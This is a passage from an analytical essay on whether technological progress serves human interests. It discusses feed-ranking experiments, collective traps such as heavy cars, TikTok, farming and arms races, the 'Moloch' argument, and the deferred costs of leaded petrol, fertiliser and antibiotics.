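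Other researchers have tried to design better feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants included a control group that kept the usual feeds. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This small change would undo about two and a half years of the gap's long-run growth in the United States. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 participants, in which changing the ranking of hostile political posts shifted the same measure by about 2 points.

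The new rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. X's own ranking therefore did not maximize the time these users spent there, and X could have used a less divisive one without losing any of that time. But users' well-being did not measurably change, and they reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, so users don't necessarily prefer a feed that researchers consider healthier.

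An eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network, had more encouraging results. According to Northwestern University (2026), people saw less contentious content with either a more diverse feed or a chronological one than with an engagement-based feed, and still had a positive experience.

These experiments suggest that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want from political content, and raising it doesn't seem to make them happier. But the measured effects are mostly small, and none of the experiments found that the standard ranking made users' lives worse overall.

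### The case for leaving it to prices

Prices combine information that no planner has, such as what millions of buyers would give up for a product and how scarce each material is. During the American Civil War, a naval blockade cut British mills off from cotton grown in the southern states. Their spinning machines didn't suit Indian cotton, the main alternative. Without a ministry having to direct them, inventors responded with a burst of patents for spinning but not for weaving, where nothing had changed.

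Governments also choose badly. The British science writer Matt Ridley argued in *How Innovation Works* (2020) that innovation proceeds by many small steps and that governments inevitably hamper it when they try to direct it. Acemoglu, who reports this view, accepts that governments have failed to "pick winners" in many cases. Recent Chinese industrial policy, for instance, has not made firms more productive. But broad support for heavy and chemical industry in South Korea and Finland brought gains.

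He answers that officials can correct markups and externalities without knowing which inventions will work. A government can tax carbon and let firms find the best way to avoid the tax. This answers Ridley well on the choice of inventions, but officials must still decide how much harm to count. In the energy estimate, that decision determines whether the planner roughly halves the ratio of fossil-fuel to clean technology or almost abandons fossil-fuel research. Economists can estimate the damage in each country, but whether Americans should pay for damage abroad is a political choice, and the affected firms will lobby over it.

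The planner in the model also knows every markup and never gives in to lobbying, so the welfare costs in the table are what an ideal correction would recover. A real agency would probably recover less, and a bad one could make things worse.

### Falling short or doing harm

Acemoglu's estimates compare what scientists achieve under the market with what the same scientists could have achieved, not with the past, so they are evidence that progress falls short of its potential. Each estimate covers a single point in time, so they don't show whether the shortfall is growing, as one would expect if technology were drifting further from human interests.

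The model can be used to check whether an advance leaves people worse off, because it includes both the benefit of the advance and its harm to others. In the automation case, a 1% advance raises output by about 0.28% and does harm worth 0.07% of consumption, so people gain on balance. The main health estimate includes no harm. Curative medicine helps patients, and the criticism is only that prevention would have helped them more.

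Energy is different. Fossil fuels account for about three quarters of energy revenue in Acemoglu's data, so a 1% advance in fossil-fuel technology raises energy output by about 0.75%. If only damage within the United States counts, the harm equals 0.13% of energy consumption, so the advance is still worthwhile. If damage everywhere counts, the harm rises to 0.94% and exceeds the benefit. His published ratios don't show this because he deliberately uses a lower bound for the harm relative to the benefit.

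On these figures, further progress in fossil-fuel technology now leaves the world worse off, and much of the loss falls on people outside the country that uses the energy. Earlier advances may not have done so, because there were fewer alternatives and less carbon dioxide in the air. The figures also don't support the inherence claim, since carmakers moved their research towards cleaner engines when governments taxed fuel.

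## Technologies people adopt because others have

Sales can be a misleading measure of well-being even when buyers know what they are getting and don't regret buying it. Suppose a heavy car protects its driver in a collision but makes the collision worse for people in the other car. The table gives a driver's well-being, compared with a country where everyone drives a small car.

| | Others drive small cars | Others drive heavy cars |
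|---|---|---|
| You drive a small car | 0 | −3 |
| You drive a heavy car | +2 | −1 |

You are 2 points better off in a heavy car, whatever other people drive. Everyone else faces the same choice, so they all buy heavy cars and end up at −1, worse off than when they all drove small ones. In a *collective trap* like this, each person gains by adopting something that everyone would prefer nobody had. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

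A trap is different from proxy failure. Hanoi's officials wanted fewer rats but paid for rat tails, which were a poor measure of that goal. The drivers want to survive a crash, and a heavy car does help with that. They haven't mistaken a measure for the goal, so a better measure wouldn't help them. They need a way to restrain one another, such as a tax on vehicle weight.

Proxy failure occurs only when someone treats sales as evidence of benefit. A purchase suggests that the buyer is better off than they would be as the one person without the product, but not better off than if nobody had it. The maker in a trap also has an unusual incentive, because harm to non-users raises sales. The danger that heavy cars pose to people in small ones is a reason for those people to buy heavy cars, whereas smoke from a factory doesn't make the neighbours buy the factory's goods.

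### Paying to switch off TikTok

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports the best measurement of a trap, from an experiment on social media. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited American college students online and asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to leave the platform for four weeks. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and taking a sum of money, until the answers narrowed their price to a $20 range. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a student picked for the study would receive that offer if it exceeded their price, so students had nothing to gain by naming a false price.

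The table gives the average answers in three situations.

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| You leave and everyone else stays | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| You leave after the researchers have offered other participating students money to leave too | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students at your university leave, including you | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

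In the last situation, students "paid" by turning down money they would have received if the platform stayed on. The researchers said they would give the other students just enough to make up for their loss, so that concern for them wouldn't affect anyone's choice. Students who didn't use TikTok would pay even more to have it switched off, $65 on average. The average across users and non-users is $43.

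These averages have the same pattern as the heavy cars. Compared with a student on a campus without TikTok, a student who used it while hardly anyone else did would be $39 better off, and a student on a campus where everyone used it would be $24 worse off. Someone who left while the others stayed would lose a further $55, ending up $79 worse off. The $39 gain suggests that students who all quit together would each be tempted to come back, so Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that helping people to coordinate would be enough by itself.

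Users also disagree a good deal, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users would pay to have TikTok switched off for everyone, but only 46% of Instagram users would pay to have Instagram switched off, and the median Instagram user would need to be paid about $10 to accept it. Instagram is therefore a trap for a large minority of the users in the sample.

The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out, 21% entertainment and 11% addiction. Among TikTok users, the figures were 40%, 31% and 33%. The TikTok answers suggest that some of these students struggle with self-control as well as social pressure. When students ranked hypothetical outcomes, 33% of TikTok users ranked leaving alone first, above everyone leaving and nobody leaving. They could have left alone at any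 time, so a collective trap doesn't explain why they stayed.

The dollar figures are uncertain, partly because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The final sample of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users was all students and mostly women, so the results are weak evidence about older people. Four weeks without a platform may also feel very different from losing it for good.

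The joint switch-off never took place because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. They concede that their instructions may have come close to deception. Students in the Instagram part of the study put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average, so most of them presumably took the question seriously. But nobody has observed what students would do on a campus without TikTok, or whether they would still be glad TikTok was gone after a month.

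Students might also have been expressing a general dislike of phones or large technology companies. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps. Students valued these apps less when asked about switching them off for everyone, so dislike may play some part, but the average value stayed well above zero.

The result probably extends to some other products. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of people who owned luxury-brand products said they would prefer a world without those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted a new model every other year instead of every year. These answers were hypothetical, and wanting fewer new models doesn't mean wanting a world without iPhones.

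A company can exploit a trap by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. The researchers' example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, marking out people who own a different phone. *Product market traps in social media* (2026) discusses taxes, limits on children's use and voluntary agreements, but argues that its evidence most strongly supports regulating features that penalise non-users. Such regulation would let people keep using whatever they like about the product, but it would not remove the fear of missing out that they feel simply because their friends use it.

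### Farming

The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. According to one version of this argument, farmers were less healthy than foragers but had more children, so they came to outnumber foragers and could take their land. A group that kept foraging near farmers risked losing its territory, even if everyone would have been better off without farming.

The evidence on health comes from skeletons. Work in the 1980s associated the change to farming with shorter adults and more signs of bone disease, and according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, later studies have largely confirmed this. The likely causes are a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and more infection in permanent settlements. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas.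 *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports an estimate that men in South Asia became about 9 cm shorter. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, describes impaired growth among early farmers, followed by gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or roughly 240 generations.

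Researchers dispute how much of this reflects worse health. In some regions, height held steady or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" in which foragers and farmers in many regions differed less than the standard account implies.

Some of the drop in height in Europe may be due to a change in ancestry rather than in health. Farming reached much of Europe with migrants from Anatolia, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically predisposed to be taller than the early farmers. Ancestry may also account for part of the recovery in height, because the genes for height became more common again as farmers mixed with hunter-gatherers and later with people from the steppe.

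*From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more general difficulty, which archaeologists call the osteological paradox. Disease takes time to mark a bone. Someone who dies of an infection within days leaves an unmarked skeleton, while someone strong enough to survive it for years may leave a scarred one, so a healthier population can leave sicker-looking remains. Height could mislead in a similar way. If farming kept alive some frail children who would have died among foragers, the average adult would be shorter even though fewer children died. Bones alone therefore can't show whether early farmers were healthy.

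Even if farmers were less healthy, competition may not have forced people to farm. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that they didn't know what the new diet would do to them. This is plausible for the earliest farmers, who had no farming neighbours to fear. The political scientist James C. Scott points out in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values* (2024) that domesticated plants and animals appear several thousand years before the first agrarian states, so pressure from states can't explain why farming began. Competition better explains the later spread of farming. In Europe, though, many foragers may never have chosen to farm, since migrants who already farmed settled around them.

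Farming also differs from TikTok in that people couldn't have reversed it by agreement. Once a population had grown to depend on crops, foraging on the same land could not have fed everyone. Many of the people who might have preferred a world without farming would not have been born in one, which makes it unclear whose preferences should count.

Farming eventually supported cities, science and modern medicine. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) argues that, in the long view, pre-industrial farming will look like a brief stage between hundreds of thousands of years of foraging and whatever comes next. People alive today may well be glad that it happened, but these later benefits did not help the generations in between. If the pessimistic reading of the skeletons is right, the harm came first and most of the benefit went to people born thousands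 of years later.

### Arms races

Arms races fit the table of payoffs more closely. If two rivals both double their armies, neither is safer and both have less to spend on anything else, but a country that held back alone would be vulnerable. Both governments may understand this. The same incentives influence which technologies get developed, since each side pays researchers to cancel out the other side's advances.

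The fit isn't perfect, because some countries would not prefer a world without weapons. A government planning a conquest wants a military advantage, and a small country may feel safer with missiles than in a world where a larger neighbour could defeat it just by having more men.

Nintil points out that countries don't all arm themselves to the limit of what they can afford, as they would if the trap were complete. Some have no army, Canada and Mexico live safely beside a neighbour they could never defeat, and the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it once did, though still enough to endanger civilisation. The blogger Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, adds that the United States spent years complaining that its allies in Europe and Japan spent too little on defence. Both wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which European countries sharply raised their military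 budgets. Restraint between states can therefore last for decades, but it depends on how threatened each of them feels. A university could enforce a ban on an app, but no authority can enforce agreements between rival states, so those agreements depend on inspection and the threat to rearm.

### The general argument about competition

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected cases like these in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In the essay, Moloch, a god to whom worshippers sacrificed children, stands for a system that nobody can leave even though everyone hates it.

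In this argument, people or organisations compete for something, such as profit, territory or votes. Eventually one finds that it can do better by giving up something else of value. It prospers, and the others must copy it or disappear. Once all the survivors have copied it, their relative positions are much as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. The process then repeats with the next thing that someone can trade away. In one of Alexander's examples, rats on a crowded island compete for food. Rats that give up art to spend more time foraging leave more descendants, and after some generations no rat makes art.

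This is close to an informal version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, except that rivalry drives the process instead of a robot. Like the theorem, it describes where the process ends, not how far it has gone.

Alexander gives four reasons why things are not already as bad as the argument implies. In Zvi's summary, resources are temporarily plentiful, cruelty is often inefficient, many competitions reward things people want, and people can coordinate. Alexander expects advancing technology to weaken the first three and sees only coordination as a possible long-term solution.

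The third reason is more important than this ranking suggests. Alexander accepts that companies succeed partly by satisfying their customers, but worries about cases where they can increase sales without doing so. For example, coffee growers might find a pesticide that raises yields but slowly poisons drinkers who don't know about it. Nintil replies that a laboratory, regulator or customer would probably discover the poison, and the growers would then face lawsuits. Firms must also attract workers, who can leave for an employer that asks less of them. Competition for staff and customers therefore protects some things that competition for profit might otherwise destroy, though it does much less for people who are neither staff nor customers.

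The coffee drinkers are mistaken about what they are buying, and telling them would largely solve the problem. The coffee is therefore also not a collective trap, unlike the heavy cars, where telling the drivers would change nothing. Nintil complains that Alexander's essay mixes different problems in this way. The complaint is fair, and it affects how much the essay's 14 examples prove, since better information alone would solve some of them.

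Where the problem really is a trap, agreement or law can often end it. Another of Alexander's stories, which Nintil retells, is about 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, less $1 for every farm that pollutes. A filter costs $300 a month. With no filters, nobody earns anything, and with filters everywhere, each farm earns $700. But if one farm switches off its filter, it earns $999, so the others soon follow. Alexander concludes that voluntary pacts tend to fail. A fine of $300 a month would remove the incentive to cheat, because a farm without a filter would earn $699 instead of $700. Every farm would gain from a rule that imposed the fine.

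Real governments could also fall into a trap by weakening their rules to attract business. Nintil cites research that found no such race to the bottom for pollution, but grants that education is largely a contest for prestige that nobody has managed to stop. Zvi goes through Alexander's examples and finds that in nearly all of them the worst hasn't happened. Most families don't spend everything on housing, and most communities get most people to do their share. The worst hasn't happened because the argument assumes something like perfect competition, with many sellers of identical goods and free entry to the market, and those conditions are rare. These examples are good evidence that competition hasn't destroyed everything people value, but weaker evidence about how much has been lost.

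Some technologies that spread from person to person help the people who go without them. A bed net that keeps malaria from one sleeper also protects the neighbours, since fewer infected people means fewer infected mosquitoes. In such cases the usual measure of a product's value, what buyers would pay given what others have, is too low instead of too high. Some people skip the net because their neighbours have one, so too few people buy a product that helps everyone, while too many people buy products that make life harder for non-users.

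## Technologies that solved a problem and left a later cost

In a collective trap such as heavy cars, the harm begins as soon as enough people buy the product. Other technologies do good for years before anyone notices the harm. Some of these harms take time to develop, as antibiotic resistance does, while others are present from the start but hard to detect. Lead from petrol harmed children from the start, but researchers took about half a century to demonstrate it.

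### Three kinds of deferred cost

Deferred costs fall into three kinds, depending on what people knew when they adopted the technology.

- *Unforeseeable*: nobody could have known about the harm, given the science of the time. When refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930, nobody knew that these gases would damage the ozone layer.
- *Unpriced*: people knew about the harm, or could easily have found out, but whoever made the decision didn't have to pay for it.
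- *Concealed*: the sellers knew about the harm, or had good reason to suspect it, and kept buyers or regulators from finding out.

One way to tell whether a proxy is to blame for a harm is to imagine people who aimed directly at the goal but knew only what was known at the time. They would have welcomed CFCs, which don't burn and are far less poisonous than the refrigerants they replaced. Unforeseeable harm therefore results from ignorance, not from a failure of the proxy.

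When a product's price leaves out a harm, sales fail as a proxy for benefit once further sales do more harm than good. Below that point, sales overstate the benefit, but more sales still mean more net benefit. Concealing a harm usually involves a second proxy. Regulators can't observe safety directly, so they rely on published studies and reported illness. This allows the adversarial mechanism, in which a firm whose sales depend on the studies has a reason to influence them.

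The Consilience Project mentions all three kinds but attributes most harmful side effects to naivety, meaning people didn't understand everything a technology would do. Its opening example, leaded petrol, fits this explanation badly.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors was selling fewer cars than Ford and wanted to compete with a more powerful engine. But the new engine knocked because the petrol ignited too early. On 9 December 1921, after searching for about five years, a laboratory under the chemist Thomas Midgley found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped the knocking.

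Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, that lead was not technically the best option the laboratory had found. But a penny's worth would treat a gallon, and GM could make money from it. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could take 20% of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Leaded petrol was a great success when judged by engine performance and profit.

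Ethyl alcohol also prevented knocking when it made up 10–20% of the fuel. Two months before the discovery, Midgley had driven a car to an engineers' meeting on a 30% blend and praised it. How good an alternative it was depends on its price. Midgley estimated that alcohol from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, or 20 cents for the alcohol in each gallon of a 10% blend. In 1925 Ford passed on a report of 10 to 20 cents a gallon, or 1 to 2 cents per gallon of the same blend, which was about as cheap as lead. About two dozen other industrial countries were already using such additives, mostly alcohol, so they were evidently practical. Some historians have nonetheless accepted the companies' statements that lead had no workable substitute.

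The first warnings came before leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked GM about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

In October 1924 at least five workers died within a week at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol. Others hallucinated and became so violent that they had to be restrained. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference.

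Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Frank Howard, who spoke for the manufacturers, called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". The Surgeon General had planned to spend two or three days of his conference on alternatives, but it closed in under seven hours without discussing them.

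An expert committee then studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers for seven months. It found "no good grounds" for a ban but warned that wider use or longer exposure might prove harmful, and it asked the government to keep investigating. The government didn't, and for about 40 years the industry paid for all the research.

The leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, was also the manufacturer's medical director. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant and found lead in both groups. He then found lead in villagers outside Mexico City and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But the workers who didn't handle the additive had breathed the same air as those who did, and the villagers had been exposed to lead too. Without an unexposed group for comparison, Kehoe could not have detected a harm that everyone shared. Doctors also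 used his research to set the level at which they diagnosed poisoning, which for children was 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Below that level, a lack of obvious symptoms counted as evidence of safety.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was trying to date the Earth when he found lead contaminating everything in his laboratory. In 1965 he argued that typical levels in people were far above natural ones. His funders ended his contracts, and trustees of his university pressed for his dismissal. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the history with Gee, published a study of milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Those with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs and did worse at school. A study like this can't completely rule out that other differences between the children explain the result, but researchers elsewhere found the same pattern, and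 the lead in children's blood fell when the lead in petrol did. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review of the evidence, calls the additive "the mistake of the XXth century".

The phase-out of leaded petrol began because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers planned to use to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970's much stricter exhaust limits. GM had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, so it now gained from unleaded fuel. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce lead for health reasons. The agency estimated that this would require an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry put the figure at a million in a newspaper advertisement. Manufacturers of lead additives won in court in 1974 but lost on appeal in 1976, when the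 judges ruled that the law allowed precautions before anyone had proved harm. By 1996, when the United States banned the last leaded fuel for road vehicles, young children's average blood lead had fallen from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre to 3.6. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

From the start, the price of leaded gasoline did not reflect this harm, which the companies partly concealed. They sold the additive as "Ethyl" to keep the word "lead" out of the name, and a contract with the US Bureau of Mines let them review the bureau's safety reports before publication. In 1925 they also denied that alternatives existed, although Midgley had published work on several. It is less clear that they knew what street-level lead would do to children, but they had strong warnings and avoided finding out.

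Years later, Needleman asked a DuPont employee why a company with so many good chemists hadn't developed a safer additive. Needleman recalled being told that the company's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so $100 million of research wouldn't pay. Profit had also been the reason research first turned to lead.

### What lead cost

The Consilience Project evidently took its figures for the damage from two studies, and it misreports some of the figures. The studies are *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) and a 2023 paper by Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. Healio (2023) reports the results of the Larsen and Sánchez-Triana paper.

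| The Consilience Project's figure | The study's estimate | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 billion IQ points lost by "humanity" | 824 million | Americans alive in 2015 |
| 785 million IQ points lost by children under five in 2019 | 765 million (443 million to 1.1 billion) | Children worldwide |
| 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019 | 5.5 million (2.3 to 8.3 million) | Adults worldwide |

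The larger problem is that the essay gives all three figures alongside the story of leaded petrol and attributes the first to "this single innovation". But both studies cover lead from every source, including paint and pipes.

The total loss estimated by McFarland and colleagues averages 2.6 IQ points per person. Americans born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. National surveys of children's blood began only in 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier levels from leaded petrol sales. They then converted blood lead into IQ using a relationship found in earlier studies. Petrol was the main source of exposure from the 1940s to the late 1980s, so it probably accounts for much of the loss. A study in *The Lancet*, as reported by JD Supra, estimated that removing lead from petrol raised the IQ of American children born since 1980 by 2 to 5 points.

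The deaths are much harder to attribute to petrol, because by 2019 hardly any country sold leaded fuel for cars. Medical Xpress (2023) lists food, soil, cookware, fertilisers, cosmetics and car batteries among the current sources of lead. Some of the lead in soil came from car exhaust, but nobody seems to have estimated how many of the deaths it caused.

The total is also uncertain. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates the causes of death in every country, estimated that lead caused about 0.9 million deaths in 2019, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's figure of 5.5 million is six times higher, largely because their model includes ways lead damages the heart other than by raising blood pressure. Many countries have no measurements of blood lead, according to MDedge. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to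 lead exposure* says the Global Burden of Disease project's latest estimates are substantially higher than earlier ones, so the gap may be closing. The Consilience Project writes of "hundreds of millions of deaths" from lead. At 5.5 million deaths a year, reaching 200 million would take 36 years, and at 0.9 million a year, more than 200 years.

Lead's harms and benefits can be compared without these totals. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health savings from removing lead were worth more than ten times the cost of switching to alternatives. Lead's only advantage over the alternatives was avoiding that cost, so on these figures the harm was more than ten times the benefit of choosing lead over them. The ratio may have been lower in the 1920s, when some alternatives were more expensive, but leaded petrol is still one of the clearest cases of a harmful choice in the history of technology.

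### Synthetic fertiliser

Crops need nitrogen, and most can't take it from the air. Before the twentieth century, farmers got it from manure, from plants such as clover and beans that host nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and from natural deposits shipped from South America. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the wheat supply would soon fall short of demand unless chemists found another source of nitrogen. Fritz Haber made ammonia from atmospheric nitrogen in 1909, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had turned this into an industrial process.

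People judged synthetic nitrogen fertilizer by yield, the weight of crop from each hectare, and by that measure it transformed farming. The Consilience Project accepts that almost two-fifths of people alive today would not exist without the Haber–Bosch process. This is close to the geographer Vaclav Smil's estimate of about 40%, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the figure at 48% in 2008. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, these shares equal 3.3 to 3.9 billion people. The estimates depend on what people eat. Farmers use almost a quarter of cropland just to feed livestock, so a world that ate less meat could feed more people without synthetic nitrogen.

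Crops absorb only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply. Some of the rest washes into rivers as nitrate, some escapes as ammonia, and some becomes nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. In 1945 Hunter Comly, a doctor in Iowa, linked nitrate in well water to a dangerous blood condition in babies, although the nitrate more likely came from manure and sewage than from fertiliser. By the late 1960s the biologist Barry Commoner was warning about fertiliser. In 1971 he and two colleagues estimated that fertiliser supplied more than half of the nitrate in an Illinois reservoir, but soil scientists disputed their method.

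The evidence became much stronger when researchers began regular surveys of the Gulf of Mexico in 1985. Each summer, nutrients from the Mississippi feed algal blooms, which use up oxygen as they decay and leave a "dead zone" where fish can't survive. CCCOnline's *Why is there pollution and what can we do about it?* gives this as a textbook example of an externality, since the Minnesota farmer who decides how much fertiliser to use doesn't live by the Gulf. The European Union has restricted nitrate pollution from farms since 1991, but American federal law leaves most run-off from fields to voluntary schemes.

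No single figure sums up the damage. The European Nitrogen Assessment, a large scientific review from 2011, estimated that nitrogen pollution cost the European Union between €70 billion and €320 billion a year, but this included nitrogen from vehicles and power stations. The Great Transition Initiative summarises a study of ammonia from American farms that grow food for export. Airborne ammonia forms fine particles that cause bronchitis, asthma and heart attacks, and the study found that the health costs exceeded the value of the exports by about $12 billion. That value is presumably net of production costs, because the exports supported $321 billion of economic output. The ammonia came from animal waste as well as fertiliser. Even so, the result suggests that some of this farming does more harm than good.

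Fertiliser can still be enormously beneficial overall, because the first dose on a field does much more good than the last. The following figures for one hectare are invented.

| Fertiliser | Farmer's profit from this dose | Harm to others | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 kg | $500 | $60 | +$440 |
| Second 100 kg | $100 | $150 | −$50 |
| Third 100 kg | −$60 | $270 | −$330 |

The farmer applies 200 kg because the second dose is profitable and a third would not be. Total welfare would be $50 higher if the farmer stopped at 100 kg, but it is still $390 higher with 200 kg than with no fertiliser. The second dose is a proxy failure because it raises the farmer's profit while lowering total welfare. A tax of $1.50 per kilogram would prevent this and leave the first dose profitable.

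The Consilience Project lists about 30 side effects of fertiliser, from dead zones to poor teeth, and asks whether solving famine "would simply kill us, albeit more slowly". Nitrate pollution clearly belongs on the list. Other items, such as pesticides, plastic in soil, genetically modified crops and the clearing of the Amazon, have several causes, and the Project acknowledges that the causal links vary. Many of them are blamed on fertiliser mainly because it allowed the population to grow. Anyone who blames fertiliser for the pollution of 3 billion extra people should also credit it with their lives, but the Project does not weigh the two in its list.

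As an alternative, the essay proposes regenerative farming, which restores soil with compost, crop rotation and cover crops. These methods can reduce the need for synthetic nitrogen but probably could not replace it at the present scale. Manure and compost mostly recycle nitrogen that crops have already taken up, and growing clover takes land away from wheat or rice. In 1913, nobody had another way to feed the population that followed.

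### Antibiotics

Before antibiotics, a scratch or a routine birth could lead to a fatal infection. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, and manufacturers learnt to mass-produce it during the Second World War. Doctors judged the drug by whether the patient recovered, a measure nearly the same as the goal itself.

The death rate from infectious disease in the United States fell by 2.8% a year from 1900 to 1937, mainly because of better sanitation and living conditions. Gregory Armstrong and colleagues found in 1999 that it then fell by 8.2% a year until 1952, as doctors began to use sulfa drugs and then penicillin. The death rate fell by nearly three quarters over those 15 years, whereas the earlier trend would have cut it by about a third. Antibiotics probably account for much of the difference, but maybe not all of it.

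Scientists knew that bacteria could resist penicillin before most doctors could prescribe it. In 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, who were helping to develop the drug at Oxford, described a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin. Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that patients who took too little would breed resistant microbes. At one London hospital, Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

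An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply. Using the drug therefore makes it less effective, even if every patient takes it correctly. Misuse speeds this up, for example when doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds, which viruses cause. Farmers have also fed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. A British government committee recommended restricting this in 1969, and the European Union banned it completely from 2006.

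The most comprehensive estimates come from a 2024 Global Burden of Disease study in *The Lancet*. It estimates that 4.71 million people died in 2021 with a drug-resistant infection that contributed to their death (deaths *associated* with resistance). Of these, 1.14 million would have survived if the same infection had responded to the drugs (deaths *attributable* to resistance). The study projects 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050, and 39 million in total between 2025 and 2050. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80% among people over 70.

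Neither figure measures the harm that antibiotics have done compared with a world without them. Suppose an infection kills 50 of every 100 patients without treatment, 20 if an antibiotic works fully, and 30 if the bacteria are partly resistant. Among 100 treated patients with the resistant infection, the study's method would count 30 associated deaths and 10 attributable ones. But the drug would still save 20 of them, down from 30 without resistance. Resistance would have reduced the drug's benefit by a third without leaving anyone worse off than before the drug existed.

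Some resistant strains cause infections that would not otherwise have happened, and antibiotics can disturb the gut bacteria that keep other infections in check. The Consilience Project also mentions effects on the development of babies and young children. These are real harms, but nothing suggests that they come close to outweighing the lives saved. The *Lancet* study estimates that better care for infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, more than twice its forecast of deaths from resistance. Many people still die because they lack adequate access to antibiotics, while others overuse them.

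A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic pays for the pills but not for the resistance that may later harm someone else. A patient's recovery is still an excellent measure of what the drug does for that patient, but it does not measure the effect on everyone who needs the drug later.

Profit is a worse proxy for an antibiotic's value than patients' recovery. A new antibiotic is most valuable as a reserve for infections that nothing else can treat, so doctors should use it rarely. But a firm earns money only when they use it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Britain has since tried paying manufacturers a fixed annual fee for access to certain antibiotics, however little the health service uses them. This removes the incentive to sell more, although a single country's payments are too small to support the whole industry.

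### What would have happened otherwise

The three histories differ most in what people would have done without the technology. Drivers would have paid modestly more for other fuels. Without synthetic nitrogen, billions of people could not have eaten. Without antibiotics, patients would have died of the infections that resistance now makes harder to treat.

Leaded petrol therefore gives the most support to the tendency claim, the view that technology drifts away from human interests under present incentives. The companies had a usable alternative and serious warnings, but they still chose the worse product for profit. Because they had that alternative, the case gives little support to the inherence claim. A different rule about who had to prove safety, or public money for the research that the 1925 committee's report requested, could have changed the outcome without anyone giving up cars.

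Fertiliser supports a more limited criticism, that some progress serves people less well than it could. People gained far more than they lost from its invention, but farmers use too much of it because its price leaves out the damage it causes. Dependence also makes the problem harder to correct, as it did with early farming. When a government bans leaded petrol, drivers can buy unleaded, but Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertiliser in 2021 reduced harvests so badly that the government abandoned it within months.

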